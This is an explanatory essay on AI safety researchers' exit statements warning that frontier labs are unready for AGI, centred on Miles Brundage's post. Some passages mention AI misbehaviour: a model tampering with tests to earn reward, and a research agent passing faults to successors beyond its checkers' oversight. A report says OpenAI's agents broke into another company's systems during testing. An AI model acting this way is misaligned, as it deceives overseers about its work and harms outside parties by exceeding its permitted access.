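# "Nobody is ready for AGI": the warning in AI safety researchers' exit statements

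## The statements, their authors and the terms they use

In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, after more than six years there. His last job there was to advise its executives and board on their readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most paid work at least as well as people can. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world is not ready either.

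Other people had said similar things when they left OpenAI earlier that year. More followed at OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and by September 2026 such resignations were coming within days of each other. Some of those leaving were talking about one company, some about every AI company, and some about governments and the public as well. All of them made an exit statement, which here means a public post, letter, essay or interview in which someone explains their departure from an AI company at or near the time they leave.

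### The vocabulary

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The three discussed here are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI research arm, which makes Gemini). The industry calls them labs, which is slightly misleading because they are large commercial operations. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start the company, and Jan Leike, whose statement is the earliest in the table below, joined it after leaving OpenAI.

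A model that led the field in 2024 would be unremarkable now. If someone said in 2024 that a company was unready for "more capable AI", some of the AI they meant may therefore already exist.

AGI has no agreed test, but the term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. The departing researchers use the term loosely, and some avoid it. Brundage thought the term was overloaded and explained that "ready for AGI" was shorthand for being ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely and beneficially. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026, wrote instead about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

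Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. This is hard because nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line. Developers train the model by rewarding some outputs over others, then examine the result. If they reward a model for writing code that passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests, and the developers cannot tell which from the score alone. This is a nuisance with a weak model, but the departing researchers worry about what happens when the model is cleverer than the people checking it.

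A safety team is the part of a lab that tries to keep its models from doing harm. Some members research alignment, while others test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, or build the filters that stop users from misusing them. Others work on policy or write the public safety reports that accompany a launch, which the labs call system cards. Brundage's teams led the work on OpenAI's first several system cards and started its external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix the faults. In an August report on departures from OpenAI, Fortune (2024) used the narrower phrase "AGI safety" for techniques meant to ensure that a future AGI does not pose a catastrophic or even existential danger.

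OpenAI has set up and broken up several such teams. According to Lawfare, the job of OpenAI's Superalignment team was to solve the alignment problem before a dangerous and uncontrollable system arrived. OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to the work. The Next Web reports that the team lasted from 2023 to May 2024. The AGI Readiness team, which Brundage led, ended when he left in October 2024, and a later team, Mission Alignment, ended in February 2026 after 16 months. So a report that somebody has "left the safety team" at OpenAI doesn't make clear which team they left or whether it continued without them.

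### What jobs the leavers did

"Safety" covers so much that headlines are a poor guide to what a person knew at first hand. David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026. A reader could easily take him for the head of safety from the headlines of Simon's (2026) National Public Radio interview with him, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The head of safety systems was Johannes Heidecke, who also left in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson led transparency work on the safety team. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its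 models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He was therefore well placed to know how OpenAI documents its safety work, which is different from doing alignment research.

Coxon was even further from a safety team. He worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Huamani says he spent three years in research, across OpenAI and Anthropic.

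Others worked on technical safety. Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), and led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Techyes, which mirrors a report from The Verge, carries Leike's posts about preparing for AGI. Steven Adler, whose warning Fortune (2025) covered that January, had been a safety researcher at OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma headed the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Bilal Chughtai did safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind. 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's coverage, adds that he remained optimistic that safe development was possible and had moved to BlueDot Impact,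 a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety.

Brundage worked on policy, and Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI. Futurism called Rosie Campbell a safety researcher, but in her farewell message to colleagues she described policy work on tests for dangerous capabilities, the possibility of digital sentience, and how to govern AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps. Including Robinson, four of the nine people in the table worked on policy, governance or transparency.

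### The statements in order

The table includes a statement if its author claimed that someone was unprepared for more capable AI. The claim can be about one company, all the frontier labs or the world, and it can refer to the present or a later date.

| Name | Employer | Job | Date of statement | What the person said about preparedness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Head of alignment | 17 May 2024 | "We are long overdue" in getting serious about what AGI implies, and preparing for it must be a priority | Techyes |
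| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance researcher | August 2024 (he left in April) | OpenAI is "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails" | Fortune |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | 23 October 2024 | No frontier lab is ready, and neither is the world | Brundage |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Policy researcher | Late 2024 | Concern about OpenAI's safety practices and its readiness for AI at a human level | Futurism |
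| Steven Adler | OpenAI | Safety researcher | January 2025 | The race to AGI is a risky gamble, and no lab has a solution to alignment | Fortune |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Head of Safeguards Research | 9 February 2026 | "The world is in peril", and human wisdom has to grow as fast as human power | Entrepreneur |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Pretraining researcher | 8 September 2026 | Both companies care more about winning the race than about safety, with superhuman systems coming soon | Huamani |
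| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | Safety and alignment researcher | 14 September 2026 | Little time is left to prevent widespread harm from AI | 凤凰网 |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | Led transparency work on the safety team | 3 October 2026 | AI firms are not "nearly careful enough" | The News International |

Two of these entries fit the test less well than the rest. Sharma wrote about humanity in general and, as Entrepreneur pointed out, did not specify why he was leaving. Campbell's entry is based on Futurism's description of her concerns. In her own message, she said she was leaving because, with Brundage gone and his team dissolved, she thought she could better pursue safe and beneficial AGI from outside.

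Josh Engels narrowly misses inclusion here. He left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team at about the same time as Chughtai, and *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports on the two together. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports a warning that AI could do "immense harm" within five years. That warning is about how severe the harm could be and how soon it could come. A reader could infer from it that somebody is unprepared, but counting such inferences would let in nearly every warning about AI.

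People continued to leave during the long gap between January 2025 and February 2026. Gizmodo's timeline of OpenAI departures includes Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage.

### Warnings about something else

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in the same week as Sharma with a New York Times essay about advertising in ChatGPT, and news reports often mention the two together. According to Tech Brew (2026), she compared OpenAI's course with Facebook's, pointed to how much users had candidly told the chatbot, and feared that the company would drop its pledges about advertisements because it had strong business reasons to. Other people who left make similar complaints about commercial pressure, but hers doesn't depend on AI improving further, so it is not in the table.

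Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's partnership with the US Department of Defense. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she said she was leaving on "principle" and objected to how OpenAI had gone about the deal. That objection does not imply a view on whether OpenAI is ready for AGI.

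The table also leaves out Alex Turner, although he worked on safety, because his dispute, like Kalinowski's, was over how a customer may use the technology. Turner was an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind who resigned in the summer of 2026 over that company's own Pentagon deal. Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reported that Turner had spent months urging stronger restrictions and thought the agreement lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance by AI.

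Some people have given similar warnings outside an exit statement. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was still employed there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Geoffrey Irving, who once worked at OpenAI but had since been chief scientist at the British government's AI safety institute, put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50% in a Time article.

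### The people who say nothing

The table is a selection of public statements. Most people who leave a frontier lab publish nothing similar, so these nine cases do not show how common the view is among AI safety staff, let alone among all staff. Fortune's August 2024 report named eight other researchers whose exits, in Kokotajlo's view, had shrunk OpenAI's AGI safety staff. None of them is in the table. One of them, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, explained his exit publicly and wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not the reason.

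When someone leaves without giving a reason, it is hard to tell whether they shared the warning. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024, said so on an online forum and answered "no comment" when asked why. He criticised OpenAI publicly only later. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in 2026 after less than a year, without any public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Some departures are not resignations. Around the time of Robinson's essay, three alignment and safety researchers left OpenAI, which said it had ended their employment for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who had left in July, replied that the company had not made enough public for anyone to judge whether that was justified.

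## What Miles Brundage meant by ready

Brundage's warning is the best known of the nine, and he explained it in the same post, a set of questions and answers about his departure. The line about nobody being ready opens his answer to a question about how OpenAI and the world were doing on AGI readiness. The three short paragraphs that follow change the line's meaning.

### What "ready for AGI" stands for

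Brundage thought the term AGI "implies more of a binary way of thinking than actually makes sense". He defined "ready for AGI" as being ready to "develop, deploy, and govern" AI systems that are "increasingly capable", and to do so "safely, securely, and beneficially".

The adverbs cover different failures. If a lab trains a model that behaves perfectly, but a foreign intelligence agency copies it from the company's servers, the lab has been safe but not secure. "Beneficially" adds a further requirement, since Brundage thinks the benefits of AI will not reach everyone unless governments and companies make deliberate choices about them. No lab could bring about readiness in this sense on its own, because labs develop and deploy AI, but governing it is largely a job for governments.

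The definition doesn't specify how capable the AI must be. "Increasingly capable" could equally describe next year's model or a machine that outperforms people at everything. If it includes next year's model, "not ready" is a harsher verdict than it first seems. Brundage wrote "something like", so it would be unfair to read too much into the exact words, but he clearly preferred degrees to a threshold. His team was fleshing out a "levels of AI" framework when he left, and he hoped to publish a paper on it with OpenAI.

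Brundage returned to the subject the following year in *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, which compared AI to a liquid because people can have more or less of it and because it tends to spread. If that is right, even a list of levels leaves out how much AI there is. A company might cope well with a hundred copies of a model and badly with a million copies of the same model.

### OpenAI's readiness and the world's

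In his last job, Brundage had begun to distinguish OpenAI's readiness to "steward" increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it. He counted regulating OpenAI and other companies as part of the world's readiness.

A company's readiness can differ from the world's. A careful company could operate in a country whose government has no idea what the company is doing, or a careless one could face a competent regulator. The two also affect each other. Brundage observed that regulation left much of the decision-making at frontier labs to the people who worked there. The less ready the world is, the more depends on the habits of staff at a few companies.

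His famous sentence also covers every other frontier lab, though he presumably had less evidence about them. He had worked inside OpenAI but was judging Anthropic and Google DeepMind from outside, and he offered no separate assessment of either. He wrote that he had told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were, but he did not tell his readers what those gaps were. Someone who read the post in October 2024 could see why Brundage was in a position to know but could not check whether he was right.

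### "Not controversial", and not the same as "off track"

Straight after the warning, Brundage said he did not think it was a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership. He quoted no executive in support of this, but there is some indirect evidence that he was right. He thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among others, for input on earlier versions of the post. Altman may not have agreed with every line, but the warning probably did not surprise him. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) reported for Fortune that a company spokesperson wished Brundage well and said OpenAI was excited to follow his work. The spokesperson did not dispute the warning in the quoted reply.

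Two years later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted the labs to agree to a shared limit on how intelligent their systems could be, and to have safeguards in place before each increase. They would have had little reason to ask for this if they thought those safeguards already existed. This evidence is late and concerns a more extreme kind of AI than Brundage was discussing, but it fits his description of what the leadership thought.

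If the executives accepted the sentence, they were building something they knew they were not ready for, and they could not defend this as an honest disagreement. It may still be defensible if they had good reason to think they would be ready in time.

Brundage left that possibility open. He wrote that being ready now is a different question from being on track to be ready "at the relevant time", and he called the answer a complex function of several things:

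- how safety and security culture develops, where he counted recent additions to OpenAI's board as steps in the right direction
- how regulation affects the incentives of organisations
- how the facts about AI capabilities, and about how difficult safety is, turn out
- various other factors, which he did not name.

A company has a good deal of control over its culture and much less over regulation, and nobody controls how hard the safety problem is. A lab could therefore behave badly and get lucky, or behave well and still be unready because the problem was harder than anyone expected, so "off track" would not necessarily mean that somebody was at fault.

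He gave no probability that OpenAI or the world would become ready. He came closest when he remarked in brackets that the remaining gaps were substantial enough for him to work on AI policy for the rest of his career. That shows he took the gaps seriously, but he could have planned to spend his career on them and still expected them to be closed.

### Ready for what, and by when

The distinction between being unready and being off track is clearer if we specify who has to be ready, for what level of capability, and at what date. "OpenAI is not ready" leaves out the capability level and the date.

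When a lab sells a chatbot in 2024, a person ordinarily reads the chatbot's answer before anything else happens. The lab tests the model for dangerous knowledge before launch, trains it to refuse some requests, watches for misuse, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. If all of this works, the lab is ready for its chatbot.

Suppose the same lab now has an agent that does AI research unaided. The agent runs for days, writes and executes code on the lab's own computers, and chooses each experiment based on the last. Nobody reads every step. Tests before launch may come too late, because the lab will probably use the agent for its own research before selling it. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests from customers does little to help while the lab is the only user. If the agent helps to train its successor, it could pass on a fault that might be harder to find in the new system.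 The lab would need firm limits on what the agent can reach, a way to check a huge volume of work by a system that may be better at that work than its checkers, and somebody with the authority to stop it. The lab was ready when it sold chatbots and is now unready because the AI changed, even though nothing about the lab has got worse.

Brundage was at least partly thinking of this sort of case. In his farewell message to colleagues, which the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely reproduced in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he singled out internal deployment (a company's use of its own models) as something that would become increasingly important. He added that OpenAI had limited time to improve its culture and processes.

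The date matters just as much. In October 2024 nobody had an agent that could do a researcher's whole job, so it was not scandalous that labs lacked the safeguards for one. A student who can't yet pass a June exam is in an ordinary position in September but in trouble by the last week of May. The table shows four ways to fill in the blanks.

| Who | For what AI | At what date | What "not ready" then amounts to |
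|---|---|---|---|
| Any lab | AI that outperforms people at nearly everything | October 2024 | Close to a truism, since no such AI existed |
| OpenAI | The chatbots it was then selling | October 2024 | An accusation that it was selling an unsafe product, which Brundage did not make |
| OpenAI | Agents that do research unaided | The day it starts to rely on them | A serious charge against the company. Brundage left open whether it would come true |
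| Every frontier lab and the world | The same agents | The same day | The gravest version, because no outside body could catch a lab's mistake |

Taken literally, Brundage's sentence belongs near the top of the table. He named more actors than the first row does, but he said only that they were not ready at the time for AI that was still to come. This is why he could expect OpenAI's leaders to agree with it.

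Brundage's forecasts elsewhere in the post make the warning more than a truism. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within the "next few years at most", which he noted was not much time to set up entirely new institutions. He also thought that, with the right policies, AI might make it easy to retire early and comfortably in a matter of years. Read with those forecasts, the warning means something like "nobody is ready, and there may not be long to get ready". It does not mean that anyone will fail to get ready.

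Anyone who repeats Brundage's sentence in December 2026 is making a stronger claim than he did, because time has passed and the models have improved since he wrote it.

### Why he left, in his own account

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving his company, and wrote that each had played some part and that it was hard to say which was the most important. He said the company was unready for AGI, but he did not say that this was why he was leaving.

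One reason Brundage gave for leaving was that he lacked the time and freedom to do the research he cared about. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people examined what it published, that he found it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. Meyer wrote that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say. Brundage put it more gently in his post. He considered some constraints reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but for him the constraints had "become too much".

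He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way. It is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its staff every day, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. Lastly, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already advised the executives and the board on OpenAI's readiness, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

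Readiness is part of that last reason, so it had something to do with his departure, but the lack of it mainly explains what he chose to do next. Even if OpenAI had been perfectly prepared in October 2024, the publishing limits would still have bothered him, and he would still have been a company employee giving opinions on how governments should treat the company.

Asked whether people should work at OpenAI, Brundage answered "in many/most cases, yes", and called it one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do. He recommended jobs in safety and security, and also jobs in capabilities research and product for people who would use their influence to push for more safety. This advice follows from his view of how the labs make decisions. If regulation leaves most of the choices to the staff, their character matters a great deal, and most of all at a company he had just called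 unready. He made an exception for his own field, policy research, some kinds of which he thought people could do better elsewhere.

Brundage and OpenAI parted on friendly terms. The company offered his next venture funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not ask to review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

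### Whether the mild wording hid a complaint

Lovely doubted that this was the full explanation. He allowed that Brundage might have few grievances, but offered another hypothesis in Obsolete. Suppose a safety researcher thinks the company is not giving safety the resources it needs. Saying so in public puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but it also discourages other safety-minded people from working there. That does little harm if the leadership will never change its mind, because those recruits would have achieved nothing anyway, but it could do great harm if the leadership can be persuaded. So a disappointed researcher who still had some hope for the company would leave politely and advise people to join it, as Brundage did.

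The trouble with this argument is that a contented researcher would also have written a polite post, so the politeness supports both explanations equally. Telling them apart requires evidence that would be more likely under one than the other.

Lovely took the remark about publishing constraints as a sign of some friction. He also found the timing suggestive, because reports had recently appeared that OpenAI was trying to restructure as a for-profit company, and Brundage had written in 2019 that its non-profit status was part of what had attracted him. Lovely also quoted a commenter on X who focused on Brundage's statement that he had already told the executives what they needed to do. The commenter reasoned that Brundage would surely have new things to say in future, so if he had finished telling them, he must have seen that they weren't listening.

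The timing is weak evidence. So much happened at OpenAI in 2024 that a resignation in almost any month would have fallen close to some controversy, and Brundage had written in 2019 that he had come round to the company's first for-profit arm after looking into the details. The commenter makes a better inference but overlooks some alternatives. An adviser can run out of useful things to say because the executives have accepted the advice and other people now have to carry it out. The executives can also accept the advice and then do very little, which is a failure to act more than a failure to listen. The post doesn't show which of these happened.

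In his message to colleagues, the most suggestive document from that month, Brundage said that OpenAI would not make the right decisions if they succumbed to "groupthink", and that they had an obligation to speak up even when it was hard. Some had told him they were sad to lose someone who was willing to raise concerns. He replied that people nearly always overestimate the downsides of doing so. This may hint that too few people at OpenAI were speaking up. It is harder to read it as a report that executives had dismissed his concerns, because he would be unlikely to encourage colleagues to speak up if he had just learned that it was useless.

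Meyer raised another possible reason for Brundage's departure, one that had little to do with safety. Brundage's job had narrowed over the years from a broad range of safety testing and policy research to AGI alone, while OpenAI hired senior policy people above and around him, which Silicon Valley calls "getting layered". Meyer suggested that losing his economics researchers to the company's new chief economist may have finally prompted Brundage to leave, but noted that the post does not mention this. The explanation is fairly consistent with what Brundage wrote. He complained that he had no time for topics he thought important, and the research plans in his post include AI's effects on jobs and taxes and how to spread its benefits, much of it outside the job he was leaving. However, there is no direct evidence for the explanation, and Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's questions.

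### What he has said and done since

If Brundage was holding back in October 2024, he had less reason to once he was independent. In March 2025 he sharply criticised OpenAI over a company post about its approach to safety. OpenAI had released GPT-2, an early language model, cautiously and in stages in 2019, and the post attributed that caution to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage had been closely involved in the release decisions. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he replied that none of the caution was based on that belief, and that the staged release was entirely consistent with the gradual approach OpenAI now favoured.

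Brundage was worried about the burden of proof. He thought the company was treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise meant to "just keep shipping". He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". It bears closely on readiness because preparation has to come before the danger, and a company that waits for overwhelming evidence will start preparing too late.

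Some readers in the AI safety community take his harsher writing after he left as confirming that he left over safety, though one of them conceded that this involves some guesswork. The March episode only partly supports them. It shows that he was willing to attack OpenAI in public within five months of leaving, so his polite farewell did not express everything he thought. But he was objecting to something the company published after his departure, and he praised most of it. In the remarks that Nolan quoted, he did not say that executives had ignored his advice while he was there, though the occasion would have suited that complaint. He declined to comment further.

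Most of his other work in that period was about the whole industry, as he had said it would be. Brundage listed twelve pieces in his newsletter between January and June 2025, and OpenAI appears in none of their titles or summaries. In February he argued that superhuman AI would be easier and cheaper to build than most people think, and that nobody would monopolise it. If so, one well-prepared lab would not be enough. In May he called for more attention to AI companies' overall safety and security practices, and a less exclusive focus on the properties of individual AI systems. This fits his use of "ready" in 2024 to describe an organisation. A model can pass every test a company gives it even if the company is careless about theft or about how its own staff use the model.

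In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier labs and works on standards for them, but does not conduct audits itself. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Some of the money came from current and former employees of frontier labs, whom Brundage described as people who "know where the bodies are buried". He told Kahn he had learned at OpenAI that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts, and that "they kind of write their own rules". He was much blunter here than in his farewell post, but he was still criticizing companies in general and the lack of outside pressure on them, which he had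 already discussed in 2024.

The accompanying paper is a fair guide to Brundage's current views, because he is the only one of its many authors whose listing implies agreement with all of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how outsiders could assess the safety and security practices of the leading companies. Kahn described its four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations that labs already commissioned. Level 4 would give enough assurance to support an international treaty. Brundage again chose a scale over a yes or no, but these levels measure how much confidence an outsider can have in a company, not how capable its AI is.

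He told Kahn that he wanted scrutiny in proportion to the technology's real risks, as quickly as possible but "without overstepping", and hoped it would be in place before a crisis forced it. So as of January 2026 he still assumed there was time. OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. In November 2026 it announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the pilot fell far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. With that kind of access, an outsider in 2024 could have checked Brundage's claim about OpenAI.

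## Claims about one employer

Brundage's sentence covered OpenAI, every other frontier lab and the world. Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rosie Campbell and David Robinson also left OpenAI, and some of what they wrote applies well beyond the company, though at first it all seems to be about OpenAI alone. When departing employees write "we are not ready", "we" could mean the company, the industry or everybody.

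### The substitution test

One way to tell whether a statement is only about one employer is to swap in another frontier lab's name and ask whether the speaker would still assert it and could know it.

Suppose a departing engineer writes that OpenAI launched a model before anyone had finished testing it. The engineer probably wouldn't say the same of Anthropic, having no idea whether it was true. So this is a claim about OpenAI, which might fix the problem by copying a more careful rival. Now suppose the engineer writes that OpenAI doesn't know how to align a superintelligence. The engineer would readily say the same of Anthropic, and with decent grounds, because a lab that had solved the problem would have every reason to announce it. OpenAI is only an example in this second claim, and it couldn't fix the problem by copying a rival.

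A warning is harder to interpret when the speaker would say the same about every lab but has worked at only one. Brundage's is an example, since he extended it to other labs himself. His testimony about the company where he worked deserves more weight than his informed opinion about the others.

The test applies to individual sentences, because the same person can criticise one company and a whole industry within a paragraph. It also requires some guessing about what people would have said if asked, though what they did next sometimes helps.

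### Leike and the missing computing power

In his thread on X in May 2024, Leike wrote that OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. He thought the problems involved were hard and was concerned that the company was not on course to solve them. Five months later, Brundage left open the question of whether preparations were on course. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*, Leike called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently needed to work out how to steer and control AI much smarter than themselves.

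Leike would probably not have said the same about Anthropic, because he went to work there. This isn't conclusive, since people do try to improve organisations they think are failing by joining them, and Brundage recommended roughly that. But Leike had just given up on changing one lab from within. Goldman and Kahn quoted him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities until they "reached a breaking point". It would be odd for him to go straight to another lab he thought was equally far off course. He also had no inside knowledge of Anthropic in May 2024. So his doubt about the company's course is best read as a claim about OpenAI.

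Outsiders can also partly check this claim, because he gave a reason. Lawfare quoted him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", meaning the computing power it needed for its research. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth. If that is right, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of what it was promised.

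The comparison is a little rougher than it looks, because a share of computing power depends on when it is measured and what counts as the total, and OpenAI's total was growing. If OpenAI had meant to hand over the fifth gradually, a small share in the first year might not have broken the promise. Even so, the gap is very large, and it fits what the team's leader said at the time, well before the New Yorker published its figures. This complaint is the best supported of the four leavers' claims about OpenAI's preparations.

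Lawfare concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic AI risk seriously. The figures don't establish that, because a company can sincerely believe in a distant danger and still give its chips to the product that launches next month. The shortage does show that alignment research ranked low when chips were scarce, which is itself a problem for the company's readiness.

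Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and had announced his own departure a few days earlier, gave the opposite public verdict. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI's AGI would turn out "both safe and beneficial", though he presumably knew about the shortage too. Leike's account is more informative, because Goldman and Kahn's report includes no reasons for Sutskever's confidence and farewell posts tend to be polite. Still, Sutskever also had inside knowledge of the company, so that knowledge alone is not a reason to favor Leike's verdict.

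### Kokotajlo and Campbell

Kokotajlo left in April 2024. That June, press reports described a resignation message in which he told colleagues that neither the world nor the company was ready. Brundage published a similar statement in October. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a retrospective on a personal blog, Kokotajlo also said publicly that he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to "responsibly handle AGI".

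He gave his fullest account that August, when he said that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for it. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his count of the staff working on AGI safety, which had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought people were "individually giving up" and had not coordinated their exits. He had left four months before the interview, so part of his count must have come from others.

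He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Brundage made a milder complaint about publishing constraints two months later. Such constraints matter for readiness outside OpenAI, because a regulator or a rival lab can't prepare for a danger that OpenAI's researchers have found but aren't allowed to describe.

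Kokotajlo also complained that OpenAI's opposition in 2024 to SB 1047, a California bill to put guardrails on the most powerful models, was "in some sense" a betrayal of an earlier plan. He said that in 2022 OpenAI and others in the industry meant to study the long-term risks, get companies to commit voluntarily to what they would do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and then use those commitments as a template for laws. The qualification "in some sense" matters because a company can want a law on a subject and still object to a particular bill. Kokotajlo and William Saunders had written to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith, but outsiders can't easily check that judgement about motives.

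He would almost certainly have said that Anthropic and Google were not ready either. He told Goldman that "the companies", in the plural, naturally end up concluding that it would be good for humanity if they won the race to AGI, because their incentives favour that conclusion. But his evidence for this verdict on the industry all came from his employer, OpenAI, where he had counted the staff, watched the publication rules tighten and objected to the company's lobbying.

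OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The quoted reply did not dispute the staff count. It also largely missed Kokotajlo's point, because a good record with the models of 2024 is weak evidence about AI that did not yet exist. Kokotajlo himself gave a better answer when he said that some of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects.

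Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the service that lets other companies build on its models, and later worked closely with Brundage. In her message to colleagues, she asked them to consider that OpenAI's existing approach to safety "might not be sufficient" for the far stronger AI that they believed was possible before 2030.

Campbell said that OpenAI's present approach *might* not be sufficient for vastly more powerful AI. Nearly anyone could say the same of nearly any lab, and many people at the labs would agree. She did not say that the approach would fail, or that it was worse than any other lab's. Futurism's description of her as concerned about OpenAI's readiness is fair, but it makes her message sound more like an accusation than it was. She was grateful that the company had supported what she called neglected and "slightly weird" policy research.

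A quieter remark in the same message is much more specific to OpenAI. She wrote that she could not see a place to continue this kind of work inside the company. Making the same claim about Anthropic would require knowing who was hiring there, but she was about as well placed as anyone to judge OpenAI, because the claim concerned her own job. She also told her colleagues to act with "appropriate gravitas", which Leike had asked of OpenAI's staff in nearly the same words about six months earlier.

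### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson's October 2026 essay for The Atlantic is the hardest of the four to classify as being about one employer or the industry. Its title, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", mentions only OpenAI, but he also said in the essay that AI companies in general were not being nearly careful enough, and Bloomberg reported it as a warning about the top AI firms.

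Robinson's argument begins with OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response, which the company calls iterative deployment. Robinson called it trial and error and granted that OpenAI had thrived on it. But he wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This seems right, almost by definition, because a company that relies on failures to find the gaps in its safeguards will have some failures.

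He then argued that the failures get bigger as systems become more capable. A chatbot's failure usually means that somebody gets a bad answer, but during testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Trial and error may still be worthwhile as failures get larger, because of what they teach, but not if a failure can't be undone. Robinson cited Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. According to 爱范儿, Christiano had written that there was a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If so, Robinson argued, there may be no next attempt after a mistake, so it becomes necessary to get things nearly right the first time. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes Robinson's conclusion in its headline.

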